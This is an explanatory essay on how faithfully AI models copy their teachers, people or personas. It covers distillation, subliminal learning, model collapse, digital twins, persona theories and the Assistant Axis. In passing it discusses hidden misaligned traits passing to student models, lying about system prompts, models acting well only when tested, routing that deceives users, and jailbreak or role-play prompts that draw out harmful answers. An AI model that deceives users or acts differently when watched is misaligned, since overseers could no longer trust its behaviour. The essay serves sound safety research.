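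The documents are ambiguous too. Suppose developers explain to the car that drivers stop at red lights to protect people crossing the road. The car may now cross the empty junction when the signal is stuck. But the explanation doesn't determine how long the car should wait first, or whether an injured passenger would justify going sooner. The developers may write more documents about these cases, but the car will have to interpret those too. The car might also have learned only that cars in such documents care about pedestrians, and so behave that way only in situations that resemble the documents.

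Asking the model doesn't settle which of these it has learned. Baines and colleagues' two charter models, trained with and without the 2% of conflicting assignments, had learned the charter about equally well and were about equally likely to endorse it in conversation. But when the charter's crew wasn't the cheapest, one model followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%.

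## Measuring a copy against a known original

A copy is easier to test when the original is another model than when it is a person. Researchers can put any question to both models and compare the answers, including questions the copy never met in training. They can also read the original's exact probabilities, or deliberately give the original a trait and see whether the copy picks it up. With people, such thorough testing is impossible, since nobody can send a driver through every junction to see whether a car has copied her. But researchers can at least question a person twice and compare the copy's errors with the differences between her two sets of answers.

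### Students that disagree with their teachers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often use it to get much of a large model's ability into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. The student can learn from all of the teacher's probabilities, which contain more information than its top answer. If the teacher gives a picture a 70% chance of showing a wolf and a 25% chance of showing a dog, the student also learns that the two animals look alike.

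Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distinguished a student network's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches its teacher's predictions, from its accuracy on new cases. When the teacher was a small network that reads handwritten digits, a student of the same design, given enough images, learned to agree with it on over 99% of test images. They then tried a larger teacher that sorts pictures into 100 categories. The student again had the same design, so a perfect copy was possible, but the two agreed on only about 77% of test images. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best of many training variations reached 86% agreement.

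These figures overstate how much the student copied, because two accurate models will often agree even if neither learned from the other. For example, a model that is right 75% of the time must agree with one that is right 95% of the time on at least 70% of cases. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained other students on an unrelated teacher and compared them with the original teacher. They often agreed with it nearly as much as its own students did.

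The student was large enough to match its teacher, and more varied training images helped only slightly. The main obstacle was that training didn't find the matching weights (the network's adjustable numbers). In a simplified test, the student's predictions matched the teacher's on 79% of the student's own training images after 300 passes through them, and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student's weights partway between random values and the teacher's final weights. Starting a quarter of the way to the teacher's weights didn't help, but starting three eighths of the way raised the agreement to nearly 100%.

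Some students were more accurate than their teachers, which is possible only if the copy is inexact. Fidelity also never reached 100% in the later *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), although students that matched their teachers better tended to gain more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation brought language models closer to their teachers than ordinary fine-tuning did, but that a student's closeness to its teacher was only weakly related to its performance. A student's test score is therefore a poor measure of how faithfully it copies its teacher.

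### Copying ChatGPT's manner

By 2023, several groups had claimed that small, freely available models trained on ChatGPT's answers were nearly as good as ChatGPT. To test this claim, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on conversations that ChatGPT's users had made public (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). Crowd workers who didn't know which model had written each answer rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

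On a test of factual knowledge, however, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before it learned from ChatGPT and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the model did so 13% of the time before this training and 81% afterwards, nearly as often as a second answer from ChatGPT itself (83%). In one example, the copy's answer to a technical question matched ChatGPT's in layout and confident tone but was completely wrong. Like Plato's viewers on the ground, the raters were badly placed to judge such answers, because they lacked the expertise or time to check them.

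Gudibande and colleagues think a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, and that a fine-tuning set perhaps a thousand times smaller can't make up for what is missing. Training a model to give answers it doesn't know may even teach it to guess, as in the example of the doctor's notes. The same model did better as a narrower copy, scoring 27 after training on about 6,000 questions and answers similar to the factual test. Larger base models also did better.

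The copies also learned some of ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text. All of these models were small by current standards, so the knowledge gap may be a different size in newer ones.

### A liking for cats, passed on in numbers

These copies had received less from ChatGPT than the raters believed. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a copy can also receive more than anyone can see in its training data, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

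1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining replies. The student is the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student often names cats, but how often depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed this with 25,800 number sequences in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When training could change every weight in the model, the student named cats 3% of the time. They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits the number of directions in which it can change the model. At the lowest rank,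 the student named cats 87% of the time.

Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA, because it was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when training could change every weight. Feng and colleagues found that the peak at middling ranks came from using the same learning rate at every rank. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank. It was also strong without LoRA when they used 500,000 sequences. Feng and colleagues suggest that liking cats is a simple change that helps the model fit all the sequences at once, so training favours it when memorising each sequence is difficult.

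The trait is easy to miss in testing. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned students on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, with an instruction telling the students that they were ChatGPT. In one setup, the students mentioned wolves in 98% of their answers when the test included the same instruction, but in only 13% when it included no instruction. The original model mentioned them in about 9%. When Feng and colleagues asked students for their favourite animal in one word, many answered "Qwen", the name of the model, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), training on numbers alone also changed how students represented images, shifting the representations towards the teacher's trait by 5.44% on average. Students of a teacher without a trait showed almost no shift.

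Cloud and colleagues thought that the teacher and student had to start from the same base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), using small models whose pre-training differed in known ways. They measured how much the probability of naming the teacher's preferred animal rose, compared with control students whose teacher lacked the preference.

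| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but it makes a large difference. The last column leaves out students that didn't beat the controls, so the typical gain between unrelated models is even smaller than the column shows.

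*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' explanation that a student close enough to the teacher changes in a similar direction when it learns to match the teacher's outputs. Suppose a simple model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, which both start at 1. Its preference for cats is $u$, and it outputs the number $u + v$. A teacher whose $u$ has risen to 1.1 outputs 2.1. Training a student with the original weights to match that number raises both of its weights to 1.05. The student acquires half of the teacher's extra preference for cats, although its only training example was a number.

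A student from a different base model might write $2 - u + v$ instead. It also starts by writing 2, but training it to write 2.1 lowers $u$ to 0.95 and raises $v$ to 1.05, so the same training example makes this student like cats less. Real models have billions of weights, and the theory assumes a single training step, so the example shows only why the starting point matters.

In the usual experiment, an instruction makes the teacher prefer cats without changing its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction shifts the model's internal activity in a consistent direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. When they removed this shift from the teacher while it wrote numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the shift directly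 to a model didn't make it prefer the animal, and students didn't acquire the preference either. Different models represent the same ideas in different directions, which would explain why the effect is weak from one model to another.

Some of the signal is in how often the teacher uses each number, though a person reading the lists would have no reason to think of cats. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping the frequency of each number the same. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another.

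The theory also fits Stanton and colleagues' finding that students that started from the teacher's initial random weights agreed with the teacher no better than other students did. Their teacher had trained for a long time from those weights, whereas the student in the cat experiment starts from the teacher's current weights.

Subliminal learning is a safety concern because a student model might inherit misaligned behaviour from examples that are each harmless, and filtering the examples wouldn't prevent this. The effect might also help developers whose teacher model is trustworthy. But most of these experiments involve simple preferences, and Feng and colleagues say it is still unclear which more complex behaviours a student can learn this way.

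### Copies of copies

Models now generate some of the text that later models train on. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in performance when successive generations of models train on more and more AI-generated data.

Suppose a manager's replies vary in length, with a standard deviation of 10 words. A model that learns the average length from 100 of her replies will typically be wrong by about one word, since $10/\sqrt{100} = 1$. It then writes 100 replies, and a second model learns from those alone. The second model's estimate carries over the first model's error and adds an independent one, so its variance is twice the first's. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites an earlier proof that this doubling holds generally for large samples. After $k$ generations, the variance is $k$ times the first model's,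 and the typical error is $\sqrt{k}$ words.

Now suppose that each model learns from the manager's original replies and all the replies that earlier models wrote. Generation $k$ adds only one part in $k$ of the data, so its new error counts for $1/k$ as much. The variance is then

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{k^2},$$

which never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64.

| Generation | Typical error, only the latest replies | Typical error, all replies kept |
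|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 words | 1.0 words |
| 2 | 1.4 words | 1.1 words |
| 10 | 3.2 words | 1.2 words |
| 100 | 10 words | 1.3 words |

Each model in the middle column is typically within about a word of its predecessor. Someone who compared each copy only with that predecessor would see nothing wrong, even in the hundredth generation.

Rare behaviour can disappear. If the manager cancels everything in one case out of 100 because her son is ill, a faithful copy will do so 1% of the time. There is a 37% chance that 100 replies from the copy include no such case ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). A model trained only on those replies would have no example of this behaviour, and neither would any later generation.

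*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when developers added synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing the real data with it. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this by finding that collapse generally persists with mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Position* (2025) attributes part of the dispute to different meanings of "collapse".

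The table shows how both results can be true. Keeping all the replies, including the original ones, stops the error from growing indefinitely, so the models don't collapse in that sense. But the hundredth model learns from 10,000 replies and still does slightly worse than the first did with 100. If all 10,000 had come from the manager, the typical error would have been 0.1 words, so synthetic data is still a poor substitute for more real data.

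### Copying one particular person

A digital twin is a model that simulates a particular person, using a long record of her answers. Researchers test it on questions they left out of the record. They also ask the person those questions again, because people don't always repeat their answers. If she gives the same answer 80% of the time and her twin matches her 69% of the time, the twin's accuracy is 69/80, or about 86%, of her consistency.

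This is the level that Park and colleagues reported in 2024 for twins built from interviews and surveys, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026). The same paper describes Twin-2K-500, a 2025 data set with more than 500 answers per person. Its basic twins were right 71.7% of the time, about 88% of the level that people reached on retest. But they reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested. A behavioural effect is a pattern across many people, such as choosing differently when the same options are reworded. Twins can predict many individual answers correctly and still miss such a pattern.

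Accuracy also doesn't show whether the errors lean in one direction. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 people support a policy, and their twins give the wrong answer for 280 of the 1,000, which makes them 72% accurate. If half of those errors turn supporters into opponents and half do the reverse, the twins' answers will still add up to 600 supporters. If all the errors turn opponents into supporters, the total will be 880.

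A twin can also raise its accuracy by ignoring unusual opinions. If 70% of people with a similar history would say yes to a question, a twin that always says yes will be right 70% of the time. A twin that says yes at random 70% of the time will be right only 58% of the time, although a group of such twins would reproduce the real spread of opinion. A twin can therefore score well by predicting what similar people say. Stanton and colleagues' use of unrelated students suggests a check. If another person's twin predicts a woman's answers nearly as well as her own twin does, her own twin has learned little specific to her.

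### Models trained on human advice

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, compared advice from people and models on 1,280 personal situations posted on Reddit. They used a model to sort the replies into five types: constructive support, constructive challenge, neutral practical help, "enabling" replies that comforted the person without helping her face the situation or decide for herself, and cynical replies that were harsh and offered no way forward. About 46% of the human replies offered constructive support. For three leading models from late 2025, the figure was between 91% and nearly 100%.

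Training on human replies seemed an obvious remedy. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter assistant on them in three ways. To measure variety they used the effective number of types,

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of replies of type $i$. It is 1 if every reply is of the same type and 5 if all five types are equally common. It rose from 2.33 for the original assistant to between 4.08 and 4.40 for the copies, compared with 4.08 for people.

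But the copies often chose the wrong type of reply for the situation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the type the human had used rose only from 0.08 to about 0.21. Where the human had challenged the person constructively, 57% to 68% of the copies' replies were cynical. Where the human had been constructively supportive, 27% to 31% were enabling. The copies had learned roughly how often people disagree, but much less about when to disagree or how to do it helpfully.

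In a blinded study, 178 people experienced in giving advice ranked each of the copies above the original assistant in only 23% to 26% of comparisons. They didn't see the human replies, so the study doesn't show whether they would have disliked them as well. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that popular replies on Reddit can be cruel or merely entertaining. A faithful copy of such advice would fall short of the ideal.

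Kumar and colleagues got better results when they copied only the human's approach. They used the human reply to guide the assistant towards an approach but let it write its own words. They trained it on whichever of its replies came closest to the human's approach, then used RL to improve the quality of the advice. In a second study, raters gave this version a 56% chance of ranking above the original assistant for long-term help, and about an even chance for what the person would want immediately. They also thought it slightly more likely to do harm, whereas the models that judged the replies had predicted less harm. Neither study followed up with anyone who had received the advice.

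Kumar and colleagues also used each model's internal activity before it wrote anything to predict whether the situation called for support, challenge or practical help. For the copy trained directly on human replies, the prediction was right 68% of the time, but the copy's replies took the right approach only 23% of the time. For the original assistant, the figures were 65% and 31%. Imitation made the replies worse while making this information slightly easier to find in the model, though finding it there doesn't show that the model uses it.

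### What matching answers show about goals

When the original is a model, researchers can test it and its copy on questions where a rival goal would lead to a different answer, like the voyages on which the charter's crew wasn't the cheapest. If the copy still agrees with the original, that counts against the copy having the rival goal.

A mismatch doesn't show that two systems have different goals. Training may have failed to find the right weights, as it did for Stanton and colleagues' student model. A digital twin may also fail to match an answer that the person herself would have changed a week later.

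The cat experiments show that fidelity on one kind of question reveals little about traits that appear elsewhere. A reader could compare number lists written by a cat-loving teacher's student and an ordinary teacher's student and be unable to tell which student would bring up cats in a story.

But a favourite animal is a poor stand-in for a goal, because the model gives up nothing by naming it. A stronger test would give the teacher a goal that it pursues even when this makes it worse at its other tasks, train a student on harmless data from that teacher, and see whether the student makes the same trade-off. Researchers can't run this test on a human exemplar, because they can't give her a goal and see whether her copy acquires it. They can ask her what she wants, but her copy could learn to give the same answer without wanting anything.

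## Predicting a character and being one

A husband may predict most of his wife's answers without sharing her wishes. A language model learns to predict what people and fictional characters would write, and researchers disagree about how much this makes the model resemble them. If the resemblance extends beyond the text it writes, developers can make an assistant safe by giving the model a good character to predict. Otherwise, they may learn little about the system from the good character it produces.

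### A harder task than being a person

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, thinks the likeness is shallow. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues roughly as follows about GPT-4 and models like it:

1. Pre-training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the next token of every text on the internet.
2. Predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it.
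3. Predicting all writers well is therefore harder than being any one of them, and training still rewards improvement after the model reaches human ability.
4. A system that learns a different and harder task will probably not think as humans do.

Most of his examples support the second premise. Suppose someone publishes a list of products, each followed by its two prime factors, such as 8,051, 83 and 97. The writer only had to multiply 83 by 97, but a model has to factor 8,051 to predict the rest of the line. Nobody knows a practical way to factor the product of two very large primes on an ordinary computer. Similarly, a scientist writing up an experiment has seen the result, while the model has to predict it from the earlier parts of the paper.

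Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. The manager's clone gave a probability of 0.1 to accepting any clashing meeting. Suppose her records also show when she was on the phone, and she accepts clashing meetings only during calls. A better predictor would learn this pattern and accept clashing meetings exactly when she does. It would reproduce her mistakes more accurately than the clone without being distracted itself. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who can correctly predict your errors and perform them without being as prone to error as you are.

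### What a limited predictor would learn

One reader commented under the essay that its title makes a claim about what the trained models are, while its arguments are about the task that trains them. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, developed a similar objection in a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum. He agreed that the training task doesn't stop at human ability, but thought Yudkowsky was wrong to compare doing the model's task perfectly with doing the human one ordinarily well. Part of what a brain does is predict what the senses will report, and doing that perfectly is just as hard, since it includes the work of physicists who analyse data from a particle collider as a small part.

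Kulveit added that one can infer little from a task's difficulty about what a system with limited computing power will learn from it. People would profit from predicting lottery numbers, but they don't learn to do it. A limited predictor has to use its computation where it reduces the loss most, and running the process that causes a systematic error is often the way to predict it that takes the least computation.

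For example, a child learning subtraction may always take the smaller digit in a column from the larger, and get 26 for 52 − 38. Yudkowsky's actress knows that the answer is 14 but writes 26 because the child would. A predictor that uses less computation applies the child's rule and never works out 14. Both predict the child's answers equally well. On Kulveit's view, a model might therefore think like the people it predicts in some cases and very differently in others.

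Christiano, who proposed and rejected the copycat, agreed with Yudkowsky in the discussion that such models are best thought of as predictors. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking internally, to work out what a person would say, or through the human reasoning it writes out as its prediction. To test this, developers could ask a model directly how a news story turns out, and then ask it to continue the reasoning of a person working that out step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps.

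He also gave an example of a hard task that a system can train on without learning anything difficult. In a version of rock paper scissors, you see your opponent's move in advance, but it is encrypted with a strong code. Perfect play requires breaking the code, but a player who wins only a third of the time has learned nothing about codebreaking.

### The simulator view

In 2022, a pseudonymous writer called janus proposed that a base model is a simulator. The model determines how a text is likely to continue from one token to the next, much as the laws of physics determine how everything from a rock to a general changes from one moment to the next. As the text grows, characters may appear, make plans and argue. In janus's account, the goals belong to the characters and not to the model, just as the general's goals do not belong to physics.

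A single model can write both sides of a quarrel, and it will have an ambitious villain fail if such stories usually end that way. janus inferred that a good predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any level of competence up to its own. janus also argued that pre-training doesn't reward a model for making its future text easier to predict, because the model doesn't generate text during that training, so its predictions don't affect the text that follows.

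The word "simulator" has caused some confusion. One reader took janus to mean that the model contains a picture of the Earth and runs it forward in time to predict what somebody will write next. A defender of the view answered that only the text evolves, by a rule the model has learned. On this reading, janus and Yudkowsky are partly describing different things, since janus describes what happens when the model runs for many steps and Yudkowsky asks what the network has to compute at each step. Both accounts could be true, because a network could produce convincing characters by methods quite unlike a human mind.

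The two views differ more over what we can infer about safety. If the model is like physics, the characters are the only agents to worry about, but if it is like an actress, the model is also an agent, and we have to worry about it as well as the characters it plays.

### The sober actress

Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) examines a version of Yudkowsky's comparison in which the actress plays a drunk while sober. The pessimist, Doomimir, says that predicting the conversation in a bar doesn't make you drunk. To predict it, you need to know what the drinkers know as well as what you know yourself, and being drunk would only get in the way. He thinks predicting what nice people do doesn't make you nice either.

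The optimist, Simplicia, replies that some things can't be predicted without doing them. Researchers trained small networks to predict sums on a clock face, where 10 plus 5 makes 3. They looked inside the networks and found learned methods that do this arithmetic and also work for sums outside the training data. Doomimir answers that being nice, unlike arithmetic, involves wanting something as well as knowing things. Simplicia says this doesn't matter for safety, as long as the actress always stays in character.

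Simplicia's best point is that comparing the model to an actress assumes there is someone behind the role. A human actress had her own life and aims before she took the part. Doomimir talks as though training began with an agent that already had its own aims and used a model of a nice person as one tool for getting approval. Simplicia objects that a language model is not an agent that has a model: "The model is the model." If there is an actress, something in the training must have produced her, and Doomimir ought to say what it was.

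He answers that raters reward outputs that look good to them and sometimes make mistakes, so training favours a system that predicts their judgments over one that is good. Graders made this kind of mistake when they gave the made-up confirmations full marks. He also expects very capable systems to search for ways of reaching goals, whatever else they learn.

Doomimir's strongest argument comes from an experiment in which a program learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When researchers moved the coin, the program still went to the right. Simplicia points out that moving the coin in a few percent of training games fixes this. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted this failure, since people may not get a second try with a powerful system. He thinks language models contain thousands of such mismatches that nobody has noticed.

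### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues defend a view closer to janus's and extend it to finished assistants. According to their persona selection model, pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so developers should predict the effect of rewarding an answer by asking what sort of person would give it.

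For example, a company may want its assistant not to reveal its system prompt, the instructions the company places before a conversation. The assistant could say that it has no system prompt or that it can't share the prompt. Both answers keep the prompt secret, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues expect that rewarding the lie would make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

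Several experiments besides those on emergent misalignment fit this view. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, it said that the United States had 38 states. In a 2023 experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on descriptions of an AI assistant called Pangolin that answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training had included no examples of this.

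Assistants also describe themselves in ways that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded. A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal and let it continue, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it drew this goal from stories about dangerous AI, in which paperclips are a standard example. These examples show that the Assistant is made partly from human writing, but Yudkowsky wouldn't deny that, since an actress also has to learn her parts.

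Evidence from inside the models is more specific. Sparse autoencoders break a network's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. One feature in Claude Opus 4.5 is active both when the model fails to reveal information it has and in stories about people who conceal their thoughts. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active in models with emergent misalignment. It also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Misaligned behaviour increased when the researchers strengthened this feature and decreased when they weakened it.

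Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be one-sided. Features that came from human text may be easier to interpret than features that post-training created, so researchers may report more of the features that came from human text.

### Mistakes no person would make

Models sometimes behave in ways that don't resemble any character. Models with advanced mathematical ability have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was true, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. Researchers have also found strings of near-nonsense that make models comply with harmful requests, although no one would expect a helpful person to be persuaded by them.

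Marks and colleagues explain these cases by comparing the network to an author with limited skill. Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to make a mistake, or may not have known any better. The example would count against the persona selection model only if the author had put the number there for some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. Marks and colleagues think the models' odd mistakes are mostly of the first two kinds. In the arithmetic case, for example, the network may be combining two things it has learned about the Assistant, that the character is knowledgeable and that the character says no to questions that look like tricks.

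This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any behaviour that doesn't fit the Assistant could be attributed to a poor portrayal. The explanation would be more convincing if it predicted which mistakes become rarer as networks improve.

### Shoggoths and operating systems

Marks and colleagues don't claim that understanding the Assistant is enough to explain everything an AI assistant does. They ask whether the AI has any agency outside the Assistant, where agency means roughly having preferences about the future and acting to satisfy them. They describe two extreme answers.

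On one view, the network is a shoggoth that wears the Assistant as a mask. Shoggoths are shapeless monsters in the fiction of H. P. Lovecraft. *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think* traces the image to a Twitter user called Tetraspace, who in 2022 used it to suggest that training on human feedback only hides how alien these models are. The shoggoth plays the Assistant for reasons of its own, and in an unusual enough situation it might stop. It is worse than a human performer in one respect, because its aims needn't resemble anything in human psychology. (Whether a predictor could contain a dangerous planner is a further argument.)

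On the opposite view, the network is like a computer's operating system, and the Assistant is a person in a simulation running on it. Post-training may change the simulation or add a filter, but it doesn't create a second agent. All the goals belong to the characters, as in janus's account.

On a view in between, a network may have a mechanism that chooses between characters, which Marks and colleagues call a router. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to be well informed but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to portray an Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, no character is lying, because Bob doesn't know, but the system as a whole still deceives its user. Examining Alice's honesty would not reveal the switch.

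They see reasons on both sides. Networks that started from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go through RL, without human games to copy, so agency can develop without a persona. But a language model can already simulate personas after pre-training, and adapting that ability is a simpler way to fit conversations with users than developing agency from scratch. This advantage might shrink if developers trained models on work unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories from raw sensor readings.

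### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant inside three freely available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked it the same 240 questions in each role. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activity over the answers in which it took on the role. Each average is a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers as the Assistant. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of the role points to the point for the ordinary Assistant.

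With only two numbers per role, the ghost might be at (1, 2), the pirate at (1, 0) and the Assistant at (5, 1). The average of the ghost and the pirate is (1, 1). Subtracting it from the Assistant's position gives an axis of (4, 0), so only the first number shows how Assistant-like an answer is.

Such a line exists for any set of points, so finding one shows little by itself. But Lu and colleagues also looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, without using the Assistant's position. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to ones such as reviewers and consultants. The ordinary Assistant was close to one end. The direction's cosine similarity to the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer. A value of 1 would mean the two directions were the same, and unrelated directions would give a value near 0.

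Lu and colleagues found signs of the same structure in base models. When the base version of Gemma processed the finished model's role-play answers, its activity varied along nearly the same main directions as the finished model's. They also took the axis from finished models and added it to the activity of two base models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". The completions then described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose.

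Both tests relied on a finished model, one for its answers and the other for the direction. They show that the direction was already meaningful in the base models, but not that those models already contained an AI assistant. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI.

### What draws a model out of character

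The models did not always stay at the Assistant's end. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away when the user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message predicted the position of the next answer, explaining between 53% and 77% of the variation. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept a model near the Assistant, while requests to describe its inner experience or write in a particular author's voice drew it away.

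Drift can matter to users. In one conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen answered carefully at first, but later, when the user mentioned that relatives were worried, it called the user a pioneer of a new kind of mind. The further a role had taken Qwen from the Assistant, the more often it answered a harmful question on the next turn, though the correlation was moderate. The axis measures distance from the Assistant, not how good a character is. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

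Lu and colleagues reduced the drift by setting a minimum position on the axis. If $h$ is the model's internal activity, $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ is the minimum, they changed the activity by the rule

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\ 0),$$

where $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the current position on the axis. In the two-number example, with a minimum of 3, an answer at (1, 2) moves to (3, 2), and an answer at (4, 2) stays where it is. On prompts that used a role to extract harmful answers, this cut the rate of such answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

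Marks and colleagues count the axis as evidence for the persona selection model, because post-training seems to have selected a region of a space that was already there. It is weaker evidence against the actress, since a performer who knows many parts would also need some way to represent which one she is playing. The tests used simulated users and three models that were not at the frontier and did not use extended reasoning, so drift may look different in current assistants.

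### Evidence that would separate the views

If a network had aims of its own, they might show in text where it isn't speaking as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats but left out the usual markers of a conversation. The model continued the request as if it were part of a computer file, much as a base model would. They report that this is typical and regard it as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view.

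There are exceptions. In one test, a person says she will flip a coin and ask for help with a probability puzzle if it lands heads, or with poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The text stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many pairs of tasks, it favored whichever side of the coin went with the task the Assistant prefers. Its base model typically gave the two sides about equal probability. A fair coin doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 was no longer just predicting ordinary text.

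This counts against the strictest operating system view, but several explanations remain. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences as its own. The Assistant's traits may have carried over into the other voices the network produces. Or the network may have learned to predict stories in which things go as the Assistant would like. All three predict heads, so the test can't distinguish between them.

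If the network's outputs consistently leaned towards something the Assistant does not prefer, that would be much stronger evidence for a shoggoth or a router, particularly if it happened while the network portrayed characters with opposite aims. Marks and colleagues report no such case. Some experiments with stories about AI may still conflict with their model because of how the lessons carry over to the Assistant.

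Researchers could use the child's subtraction to test the older dispute between Yudkowsky and Kulveit. They could have a model predict the child's answers and look inside it for the correct ones. If the model represents 14 internally when it writes 26, and removing that representation makes its prediction worse, the model works like the actress. If it contains only the child's rule, it is better described as Kulveit's predictor, which needs less computation. The result could differ between models or kinds of mistake. Neither Marks and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues report such an experiment.

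A network might also stay in character only because it recognised that it was being tested. Doomimir compares this to a con man who repays five dollars in the hope of a larger loan. Such a network would pass the coin test as easily as one with no hidden goals. Simplicia sees no sign of this in GPT-4, the model she uses, but researchers would have to check again for each more capable model.

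## Could an accurate imitator of humans still be dangerous?

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. They do worry about other kinds of AI, especially agents that RL has trained to plan over the long term, and they want regulators to treat imitators differently. Their basic argument is simple:

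1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did so would accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one.
4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.
5. It will therefore probably not do this.

The conclusion covers only extinction. An imitator could defraud pensioners, help a dictator or start a war and still be a good imitation, since people have done all of these things. Cohen and Hutter also argue that, because training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from humans, anyone who expects it to destroy humanity bears the burden of justifying every step in that scenario.

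### What people would do with total power

The first premise is true, but that may be because nobody wanted to rule the world or because nobody could. Some conquerors kept going until their armies stopped. The records fit both "people don't take over the world" and "people take what they can get", just as the driver's records fit several goals until she met the stuck signal. If an imitator ever had the means to take control, no record would show what a human would do with the same means.

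A defender could reply that people gain power slowly and most stop once they are comfortable, so a faithful imitator would stop too and might never come near such power. This is plausible for a copy of the manager, but less reassuring for a base model, which has also learned from the writings of very ambitious people.

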